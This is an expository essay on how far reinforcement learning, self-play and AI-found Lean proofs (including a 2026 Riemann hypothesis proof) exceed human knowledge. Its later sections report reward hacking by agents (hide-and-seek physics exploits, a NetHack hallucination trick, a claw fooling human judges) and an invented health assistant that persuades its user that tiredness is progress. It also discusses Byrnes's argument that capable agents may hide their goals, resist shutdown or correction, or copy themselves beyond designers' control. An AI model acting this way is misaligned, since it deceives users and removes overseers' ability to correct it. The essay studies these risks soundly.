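R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% looks like a large gain in ability. But the base model may already have been able to solve most of the problems occasionally, in which case training only made it more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for a single problem

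pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%, so its pass@1 is 6%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, which raises pass@1 to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only the first. The base model's chance of solving the second problem at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%.

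Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained a model with seven billion weights on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. The base model doesn't seem to have succeeded by lucky guessing. Researchers read its solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right in another test, and found at least one sound solution for 24.

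Yue and colleagues' explanation resembles the earlier point about search in Go, where a network trained on human games may never try a rare strong move. There are so many possible texts that a model starting from random weights would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining on human text makes success possible, but it also determines which solutions the model tries, and reinforcement learning can reward only those. They therefore call pretraining a "double-edged sword". Imitating a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate however many attempts the model was given, presumably because those solutions included approaches the base model would not have tried.

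The run in the table lasted 450 steps, against R1-Zero's 10,400, so the training may have been too short. The team left open whether training on a much larger scale would let the trained model overtake the base model, but the results gave little sign of this, since pass@256 was still falling when the run ended. Making 32 attempts per problem during training, instead of eight, helped slightly but didn't reverse the result.

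Treating pass@k as the limit of a model's ability is also conceptually problematic because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would produce every correct solution with enough attempts. The untrained AlphaZero could likewise have played any winning game by chance, yet nobody would say that training only made it more reliable. Any limit inferred from pass@k therefore depends on how many attempts are considered realistic.

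This matters most for long solutions. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice the ability to prove the theorem would be new. Training on the long proof alone would not produce this ability, because all 16 attempts would fail and leave the model nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a related case for ordering the problems so that the model always has some it can sometimes solve.

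Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes models that had learned two operations, f and g, but had never seen them combined as f(g(x)). The models learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, and this ability carried over to new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar test with chains of algebra problems. After seeing worked examples of two-part chains, a model learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Without such examples it didn't improve, although it could solve each part separately. Some combinations may appear too rarely in a model's attempts for training to find them unaided.

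The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found was still an open problem in late 2026. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. It bases this on a test of a model with 14 billion weights, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those values match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may come from a single problem.

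Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems seems mainly to make small models more reliable, and it often makes their answers less varied. It can add abilities when easier problems or a few examples help the model start solving harder ones. Pretraining on human text therefore strongly influences what a model discovers, but these experiments don't show that it sets a fixed limit. AI systems have also proved theorems that no person had proved, though such proofs don't show which part of training made them possible.

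### Without any human text

All the models so far had learned from human text before the experiment began. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced that pretraining with self-play between two networks that started from random weights, as described in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner tries to predict their output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

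The programs run on a universal machine, a simple computer that could carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. It has a row of cells that each hold a number, and eight basic instructions, such as moving to the next cell, adding one or printing the current number. For example, the program `+[.++]` adds one to an empty cell, then repeatedly prints the number and adds two, which gives the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, ... Every string of instructions is a valid program, so the generator cannot make a syntax error. Programs can also read random numbers.

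The hardest part was deciding which programs to reward. The team first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random numbers, from which there is nothing to learn. The final reward favours output that would push the learner's weights along the path they have recently been taking:

reward = |Σ P · g · m|

The sum is over all the learner's weights. For each weight, g is the change this output calls for, m is how far the weight has moved over roughly the second half of training so far, and P is a scaling factor from the training method.

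Suppose the learner has only two weights, which recently moved by 3 and 0, and P is 1 for both. Output with a useful new pattern might call for changes of 0.5 and 0.1, which earns 1.5. Output that the learner has already mastered might call for changes of 0.01 and 0, which earns 0.03. Random output might call for changes of 0.05 and 0.9, a large change in an unrelated direction, which earns 0.15. In a real network with millions of weights, the effects of random output mostly cancel out.

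The team then tested the learner on real data that it had never trained on. Its error is measured in bits per byte, where 8 bits corresponds to guessing evenly among all 256 values and lower is better. As the computation C increased, the error closely followed the curve

error = E + A · C⁻ᵇ

Here E is the error that more computation cannot remove, A is a constant, and b determines how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. The first two columns of numbers come from small learners with one million weights, and the last two give the exponent b.

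| Data | Error after self-play | Error after random programs | b with self-play | b in published work with real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.83 | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio | 2.27 | 3.93 | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

An exponent of 0.123 means that ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. Despite its higher exponents, self-play can still predict worse than training on real data, because its floor can be much higher. An error of 5.34 bits on text is poor, since someone who knew only how common each character is in ordinary English would get roughly 4.5.

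The DNA result is also less impressive than it looks. The files use only eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case. A predictor that used only this fact would score 3 bits per symbol, almost exactly the score of the learner trained on random programs. Upper and lower case come in long runs, and a predictor that also used this pattern would score close to 2 bits. The self-play learner may have learned little more than these two regularities.

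The comparison with random programs is more convincing. Both learners had access to the same programming language, so the difference comes from the generator's choices. Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs that printed Fibonacci numbers, geometric sequences, and quadratic and cubic sequences. The team found none of these among 164 million random programs, the equivalent of more than 53,000 rounds. But it looked only for familiar kinds of sequence, so it could not tell whether the generator had also found patterns that mathematicians would not recognise.

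A human prior still helped where it suited the data. Learners trained on text from randomly generated grammars, a format people designed to resemble language, did better than the self-play learners on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

The training itself used "zero data", but Cowsik and colleagues used errors on web text and DNA to choose the learning rates, the batch size and how far the generator could stray from random programs. Images and audio are cleaner tests because they weren't used this way. The team also added ten shortcut instructions, such as one that clears a cell, because people who program in such languages often need them, and gave the learner a transformer layout like that of ordinary language models. The learner still got no examples of English, but people influenced more than the rules of the machine.

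The learners had fewer than 25 million weights, so it is unknown whether the method would work for models thousands of times larger. Its most immediate practical use may be to speed up later training on other data. A self-play learner then trained on audio needed 320 million bytes to reach its final level, compared with 496 million for a learner that started from random weights. The difference in error between the two had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

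### General structure and contingent information

To explain why a learner can get better at predicting data it has never seen, Cowsik and colleagues distinguish between two things that data can teach. General structure consists of patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition, nesting and counting. Contingent information is specific to the world that produced the data. They propose that error depends on both:

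error = E + A / Nᵅ + B / D_cᵝ + C / D_uᵞ

N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information it has received, and D_u the amount of general structure. A, B, C and the exponents are constants. Ordinary pretraining increases both D_c and D_u. Self-play can increase D_u as long as compute is available, but it leaves D_c unchanged, so the third term becomes part of a minimum that more self-play cannot lower.

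The formula fits the results, but the team proposed it to explain them, and the fit depends on assuming that self-play produces general structure at a suitable rate. Nobody has measured the two quantities separately. The distinction doesn't depend on the formula, since nobody could work out by computation alone, for example, which side of the road people drive on.

Like driving conventions, most facts about people are contingent. General structure may help a learner recognise that sentences contain nested phrases, or that a few words make up much of any text. But the learner cannot work out from that structure which sound means "dog" in English, what two people have promised each other, or which of two outcomes a patient would prefer. It has to get such facts from people or from traces of what they do.

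## Computer-found proofs that people can check but not yet follow

The AI-found proof that people currently find hardest to follow came from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. This is surprising because mathematics is the subject outside games where one would most expect a system to do without human data. Mathematics depends on very few contingent facts, and a computer can check a proof as strictly as the rules of Go determine a winner.

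### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for definitions, statements and proofs. Mathematicians "formalise" a proof by rewriting it as code that Lean can verify, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains. For example, the square of an odd number is odd because an odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square, 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, has the same form. The Lean proof supplies the expression 2k² + 2k, and Lean checks the algebra. A proof passes only if a small core program, the kernel, accepts every step, regardless of who found the proof or whether anyone understands it. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

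The kernel can itself contain errors. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug that has since been fixed. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year. Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several independently written checkers, and Breitner built one that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

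### Unreadable proofs before machine learning

Computers produced proofs that nobody could read long before they were trained to do mathematics. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes two well-known cases. One is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,936 cases and had a computer check them all.

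The other case is the question of whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. A computation in 2016 showed that this is impossible. Its record takes up about 200 terabytes, or 100 billion pages at 2,000 characters a page, and checking it takes a computing cluster about two days.

No one can take in either proof as a whole, but a student could follow any single step, so the proofs are not unfamiliar. The programs worked through cases in a way that people had designed, and they learned nothing from people or from experience.

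### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in full in 2025, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean, with the same combination of neural network and tree search. A position is the list of statements left to prove, and a move is a Lean instruction, such as "argue by induction", that changes the list. The program wins when Lean accepts the finished proof. Unlike a move in Go, an instruction can split one statement into several, all of which the program must then prove.

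AlphaProof's network first learned from code and mathematical text, then imitated human proofs from Mathlib. The program also needed problems, because a prover has no opponent to supply new situations. DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements.

DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and 35 in 2025, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The first score met the silver-medal standard and the second met the gold. AlphaProof contributed to the 2024 result. The 2025 result came from a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so the improvement did not come from using less human text. But the two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to human text. A fair test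 would train one prover with human proofs and an identical one without them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. For one million it gives 78,628, while the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards,

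|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x

where π(x) is the true count. The error may grow, but not much faster than the square root of x.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version of it, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then called that number a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure is about 60,000.

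The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted it. Rubinstein found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption.

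Human knowledge entered this proof in several ways. Claude had learned from human text, and Alpöge guided it for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simpler setting and steering Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites press coverage in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio judges that the argument also draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A system trained on human data can evidently produce something that people can't yet follow.

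### What mathematicians have understood so far

The overall plan of the proof is fairly simple. It bounds a single quantity V from below and from above:

H − e₁ ≤ V ≤ H − m · r + e₂

V measures the size of a large family of functions, which the proof builds in chains of m steps. The error in a weighted count of primes is r, and e₁ and e₂ are smaller error terms. H is a huge term that nobody has to calculate, because it cancels when the two bounds are combined:

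m · r ≤ e₁ + e₂

Longer chains help because they multiply r by a larger m, but they also make the error terms grow. As a simplified example, suppose that e₁ + e₂ = x + m². Then r is at most x/m + m. For x = 10,000, chains of 10 or 1,000 steps limit r to 1,010, while chains of 100 steps limit it to 200. The best length is the square root of x, which gives a bound of the size the hypothesis requires. Claude proposed this length, and Alpöge singles it out as a step that will amaze other mathematicians.

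Filling in the plan is much harder. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI models, runs to 265 pages and still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition in 300,000 lines. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists other work from the same days, including a 73-page account in which Jimmie Adriazola marks the steps he takes on trust. The company Axiom has already extended the method to further cases, though its results so far depend on three published theorems being correct. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof.

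People still don't understand the proof in the sense that matters most to mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent advocate of Lean, told Fortune (2026) that understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain", so that you could regenerate it from the idea. He said of the Riemann hypothesis in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The proof's original length was a poor measure of its difficulty. Alpöge suspected that most of the code was unnecessary, and the shorter version omitted more than 99% of it. Anthropic also had Claude formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, which took 13 million lines, although mathematicians have understood Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof since the 1990s. Yu and Jia had argued that machine-made proofs seem to resist compression. Some theorems have no substantially shorter proof within a given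 formal system, but the first version of the Riemann proof was far longer than it needed to be.

### Whether the proof needed new mathematics

*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, tries to measure how widely the proof draws on existing mathematics. Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then sorted the files of five Lean proofs into those fields by the names of the files and of the results in them. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, and when one step uses another, the two are in different fields 29% of the time. Both figures are the highest of the five proofs. The other four are an AI-found proof about the equations of fluid flow and three proofs by people, including Wiles's.

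Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated the map automatically. The software also assigned steps to fields more roughly for two of the comparison proofs than for the rest. A shorter proof of the same theorem might pass through fewer fields.

According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. The map can't settle this, because every file on it had to be assigned to an existing field. But Zador's account fits the mathematician Terence Tao's remark in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas nobody had connected before. The evidence so far favours a new connection. Zador compares Claude's approach to the massive search of the chess computer Deep Blue and adds that only an AI trained on the literature of every field could search across all of them at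 once. If so, training on human data widened this search rather than limiting it.

Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that real difficulty is a sign of a badly chosen setup. If so, the proof's length is not evidence that Claude has a concept people lack. Claude may have lacked the right concept too and made up for it with a lot of work, much as KataGo needed many separate examples instead of one general rule about liberties.

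### Proofs that people have digested

Mathematicians have absorbed several other AI-found proofs from 2026 much more easily. One concerns the 3SUM problem, which is to determine whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that every method needs roughly n² steps, but in October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published one that needs about n^1.9992. They also published a similar improvement for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For a million numbers, the 3SUM method saves about 1% of the steps, all else being equal, so the result matters mainly because it refutes the assumption. Alman and Vassilevska Williams started from a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model and simplified and strengthened it, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

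The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture says that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in November, using another unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson reported that experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

Reusing an idea is better evidence of understanding it than claiming to understand it. In May, OpenAI published a disproof of a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Within a week, according to The Decoder, people had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Proofs that use new ideas can also be short. Physics World reports that a language model took an approach mathematicians had not tried and solved, in less than a page, a problem they had failed to solve for 60 years.

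OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October, is the strongest evidence that a computer-found proof can contain something new. The conjecture implies that, under a widely held assumption, no efficient algorithm can even slightly beat the standard approximation methods for many optimisation problems. Aaronson reported that month that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. This is one expert's early judgement, and a new construction may still consist of familiar parts. But it counts against the idea that a model trained on human text can only repeat what people already know.

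| Proof | What people can follow | How it exceeds human concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem; Pythagorean triples | The method and any single case | Unsurveyable |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | The whole proof, in simplified form | Unfamiliar until people learned it |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | The whole proof | Unfamiliar until people learned it |
| Unique Games | At least enough to recognise the construction as new | Unfamiliar |
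| Riemann hypothesis | The plan and parts of the argument | Unsurveyable for now, with some unfamiliar ideas |

None of these proofs is known to be beyond human understanding. People can understand each line of a Lean proof, because every line applies a rule that people wrote down. An idea that organises the lines might still be beyond them, but two weeks of work on the Riemann proof is far too little to suggest that.

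### Whether an unreadable proof is knowledge

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. In their view, proof is special because it gives a person reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. A trained reader can, in principle, check it alone. Someone who accepts 17 million unread lines is trusting software instead.

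The mathematician David Bessis objects for a different reason. He thinks mathematics exists to improve human understanding, and that the intuitions people gain while proving a theorem are worth more than the proof. Lean proofs written by AI contain few abstractions that people can use, so he expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible part and a growing store of verified results that nobody has ever understood.

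Still, a proof can be useful before anyone can explain it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had already derived hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis. The checked proof makes all of them unconditional. A readable proof can also be wrong. A 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. McBurnett reports that about ninety people, working with coding agents, found 293 false statements in it and showed that it depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

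Long before AI, mathematicians also relied on work they had not checked. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, fills about ten thousand journal pages. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians have to trust each other outside their own fields. People can even check a proof before they understand it. According to Lean (2026), Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified it without fully understanding it.

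A checked proof therefore lets people know that a theorem is true, on better grounds than most long human proofs provide. It doesn't by itself show why the theorem is true or give people a method they can use elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing, but what's missing is understanding of the theorem rather than grounds for believing it.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, written before the Riemann proof, explains why this loss matters. Solving a hard problem used to also produce new techniques, trained students and better theories, so mathematicians could measure progress by the number of problems solved. AI can raise that number without producing the other benefits. Tao divides the work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and building it into the standard theory.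 He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if it had been formally verified. The Riemann proof was verified in a day but has not yet passed the explanation stage.

More polished writing from AI may not solve this. Tao notes that human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. A text that presents every step as equally easy is harder to learn from. The last stage also takes the longest and can change a result the most. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini needed 500 pages for a nearly complete proof that equations of the fifth degree have no general solution formula, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel needed six. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that even Abel's proof is now largely forgotten. The concepts Évariste Galois developed for the same question, however, transformed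 algebra.

Tao adds that AI models learn from the theories this last stage has produced. If mathematicians stopped digesting proofs, later models would lose a source of well-organised ideas. Those models might learn from undigested formal proofs instead, but we don't know how well that would work.

### What people still have to understand

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they think it does. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a very short proof, since any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't prove anything about primes.

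For the Riemann hypothesis this danger is small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude did not choose the wording. The statement takes only a few lines and concerns the zeta function, whose values depend on the primes. Every input at which the function equals zero must have real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Even so, a reader has to know how Lean treats special cases. In Lean every function has a value everywhere, so 1/0 is defined as 0. The zeta function has no natural value at 1, so Mathlib assigns a value there, and the statement explicitly excludes that point.

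Checking the Lean code also doesn't verify an explanation in ordinary language. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow has both a Lean version and a written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the two do not correspond. Someone who trusted the written argument because of the Lean check would be relying on reasoning that no checker had examined.

People can leave millions of lines of proof to a machine in this case because the statement being proved is short and experts agreed on it in advance. They still have to understand that statement and the definitions behind it. Outside mathematics, people often can't write down what they want nearly as precisely.

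## Setting goals for a system that starts without human norms

The goal "win at Go" can be stated exactly, and any legal way of winning is acceptable. Nobody can define "be helpful" that precisely. Someone who asks for help getting fit also wants to avoid injury and keep their job and friends, but wouldn't think to say so. A human fitness trainer already knows this, while a system trained from scratch would have to learn it from its reward and experience.

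Designers reward something they can measure and hope it rises and falls with what they want. According to Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

### How a search for strategies finds exploits

A single training run can produce both clever strategies and reward exploitation. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which two teams of programs played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, walls and ramps. In the first version the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the hiders learned to block doorways and the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps, the kind of invention the researchers had hoped for.

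But the programs kept finding new tricks. The simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them into the hiders' shelters. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall and disappear. The researchers considered some of these tricks ingenious and others bugs, but training reinforced both because each helped a team win.

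A more thorough search is more likely to find such flaws. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a mistake in the reward and earns more than any honest plan. A search that tries n plans at random finds at least one exploit with probability

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If one in 10,000 possible plans exploits a flaw in the goal, a search that samples plans at random has a 1% chance of finding at least one exploit in 100 plans, 63% in 10,000 and more than 99.99% in 100,000. AlphaGo's network trained on human games also put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at one in 10,000. A search thorough enough to find such rare moves will probably also find equally rare exploits, if there are any.

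In one task in the video game NetHack, a program must descend through a dungeon full of monsters to find a character called the Oracle, somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier programs often failed. A new one was scored as successful 40% of the time, but it never left the first level. It hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mould, which made its character hallucinate. Every monster then kept changing its appearance, and when a neighbouring one looked like the Oracle, the automatic check counted that as success. No earlier method tested on the task had found this trick. The researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored the game better.

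Human judges can be fooled too. In another experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched pairs of video clips and chose the one in which a robot claw came closer to grasping an object. Because the camera showed only one angle, the claw could earn reward by appearing to grasp the object, and it learned to hover between the object and the camera. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

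### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured consequences, because they think having people judge actions in advance limits how well an agent can perform. They list many possible measurements, including exam results, profit, energy consumption and pain. An agent that maximised only one of these would be hard to direct, so they propose a reward that people can adjust.

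A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and return a single number, the reward. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user asked for help with Spanish, it might return their exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they were. Training would then run on two levels, with the agent learning to maximise the current reward while the system used these reports to adjust the network and increase users' satisfaction. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of independent learning.

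An invented health assistant shows how this could work. Let the reward be a weighted sum, which is simpler than the network they have in mind:

reward = w₁ · h + w₂ · s + w₃ · e

Here h is the fall in the user's resting heart rate in beats per minute, s is the extra sleep in hours, and e is how energetic the user reports feeling, from −2 to +2. The weights start at 1, 2 and 0, so at first the user's report doesn't count.

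| Plan | h | s | e | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily walks | 4 | 0.5 | +1 | 5 | 6 |
| Punishing exercise and a strict bedtime | 8 | 1 | −1 | 10 | 3 |
| Heart-slowing medicine the user doesn't need | 12 | 0 | −2 | 12 | 0 |
| The same medicine, and persuading the user that tiredness is progress | 12 | 0 | +2 | 12 | 12 |

The assistant first recommends the medicine, which lowers the heart rate without improving fitness. The exhausted user complains, and the upper level changes the weights to 0.5, 2 and 3. Daily walks now score higher than either the medicine alone or the punishing exercise, so the feedback has corrected a bad reward, as Silver and Sutton intend.

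The last plan still gets the highest reward. Once the reward depends on what the user reports, the assistant can increase it by changing the report instead of the user's health, much as the claw changed what its judges saw. An assistant that was bad at persuasion would not find this plan, so the problem gets worse as the assistant becomes more capable. Someone else, such as a doctor, might notice and correct the reward again, but only if the assistant hadn't convinced them too.

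Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour. People could also correct a bad reward gradually. If an agent were rewarded for making paperclips, for example, the reward could be changed in response to human concern before production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them, and admit that it can't guarantee perfect alignment. They add that real-world experiments take time, which may slow down any self-improvement.

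### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on aligning agents that learn mainly from experience, agrees in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that such agents could become far more capable than people. But he argues that the proposal doesn't explain how to make them want what their users want.

One objection is that all the rewards the system can choose from may be harmful. If it can adjust 100 weights, one for each measurement, but every combination leads a very capable agent to do something harmful, then no way of choosing among them will help. Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". For example, an agent that wanted its user to be fit might prefer to force them to exercise forever. Forbidding the worst plan only leads the agent to the next worst, as happened when the health assistant added persuasion to the medicine.

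Byrnes generalises from examples to the claim that every combination is dangerous, but he doesn't prove it, so some combination might be safe. The burden of proof seems to lie with the people who propose the method, though, and Silver and Sutton don't name a reward that would still be safe if an agent maximised it very effectively.

Byrnes also argues that an agent may not want what its reward measures. Like AlphaZero's search, an agent in the world would judge its plans by a learned estimate of their value, and that estimate can differ from the reward in situations the agent hasn't experienced. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because taking it conflicts with their present values, even though it would be highly rewarding. Some people with an alcohol problem even take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant,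 which in effect changes their own reward. This is admirable in a person, but in an AI system it would mean that the designers could no longer tell from the reward what the system was trying to do.

Continual learning corrects most such errors, since the agent soon finds out what its actions lead to. The correction comes too late if the action can't be undone, such as when an agent copies itself to computers its designers don't control.

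The deepest disagreement is about correcting agents by trial and error. Researchers currently train an agent, see what goes wrong, change the reward or the environment, and train again. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program scored about 20% more points than human players by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. A designer could fix this by removing the targets or rewarding progress around the course. Byrnes expects such repairs to work for some time and to make the products more impressive and profitable, but to fail once an agent can foresee that people might shut it down or change its goals. The agent would then plan around that obstacle as it would any other, for instance by hiding its goals.

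The exploits that Dharna and colleagues collected don't show whether this will happen. Researchers repaired most of them easily, but the programs that played hide-and-seek had no information that researchers existed. The collection is good evidence that reward exploitation is common, but it provides almost no evidence that repairs will still work on an agent that predicts them.

Designers could limit the danger by rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. An agent whose rewards don't depend on what happens next year has little reason to prevent someone from changing its goals. However, it would lose the ability to pursue long-term plans, which Silver and Sutton consider one of the main attractions of their approach. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton hope for effective strategies that people don't understand, while a different DeepMind team, working on a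 training method called MONA, considers such strategies a danger.

### Replies to the critique

Sutton answered Byrnes on X, and Byrnes replied. The paper contains a partial answer, since Silver and Sutton claim only that people can often correct a bad reward gradually. That is a reasonable expectation for current agents, but it doesn't address an agent that resists correction.

One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward exploitation anyway before they can build extremely capable systems, because an agent that cheats on its tasks doesn't learn to do them. Commercial pressure would then produce the tools that alignment needs. Another reader replied that developers might remove the cheating from every situation they tested but leave it in more extreme ones. KataGo's repeated losses to new ring attacks support this reply.

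A reader argued that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to care only about its own reward, so any concern for the outside world has to come from somewhere else, as people's came from evolution and culture. Byrnes disagreed, using the example of an agent that earns a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, because the press comes before the reward. It might regard cutting open the wall and joining the wires as destroying the thing it values. In this account, an agent trained from scratch can care about things in the world, but its designers still have to find a reward that makes it care about the right ones.

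Byrnes thinks such a reward probably exists. The human brain seems to contain one, since many people find kindness and belonging rewarding in themselves, but nobody knows how that part of the brain works. If researchers copied it into a machine, the machine could learn without any human examples and still have a very strong human prior, in the form of social drives.

### Ineffable Intelligence

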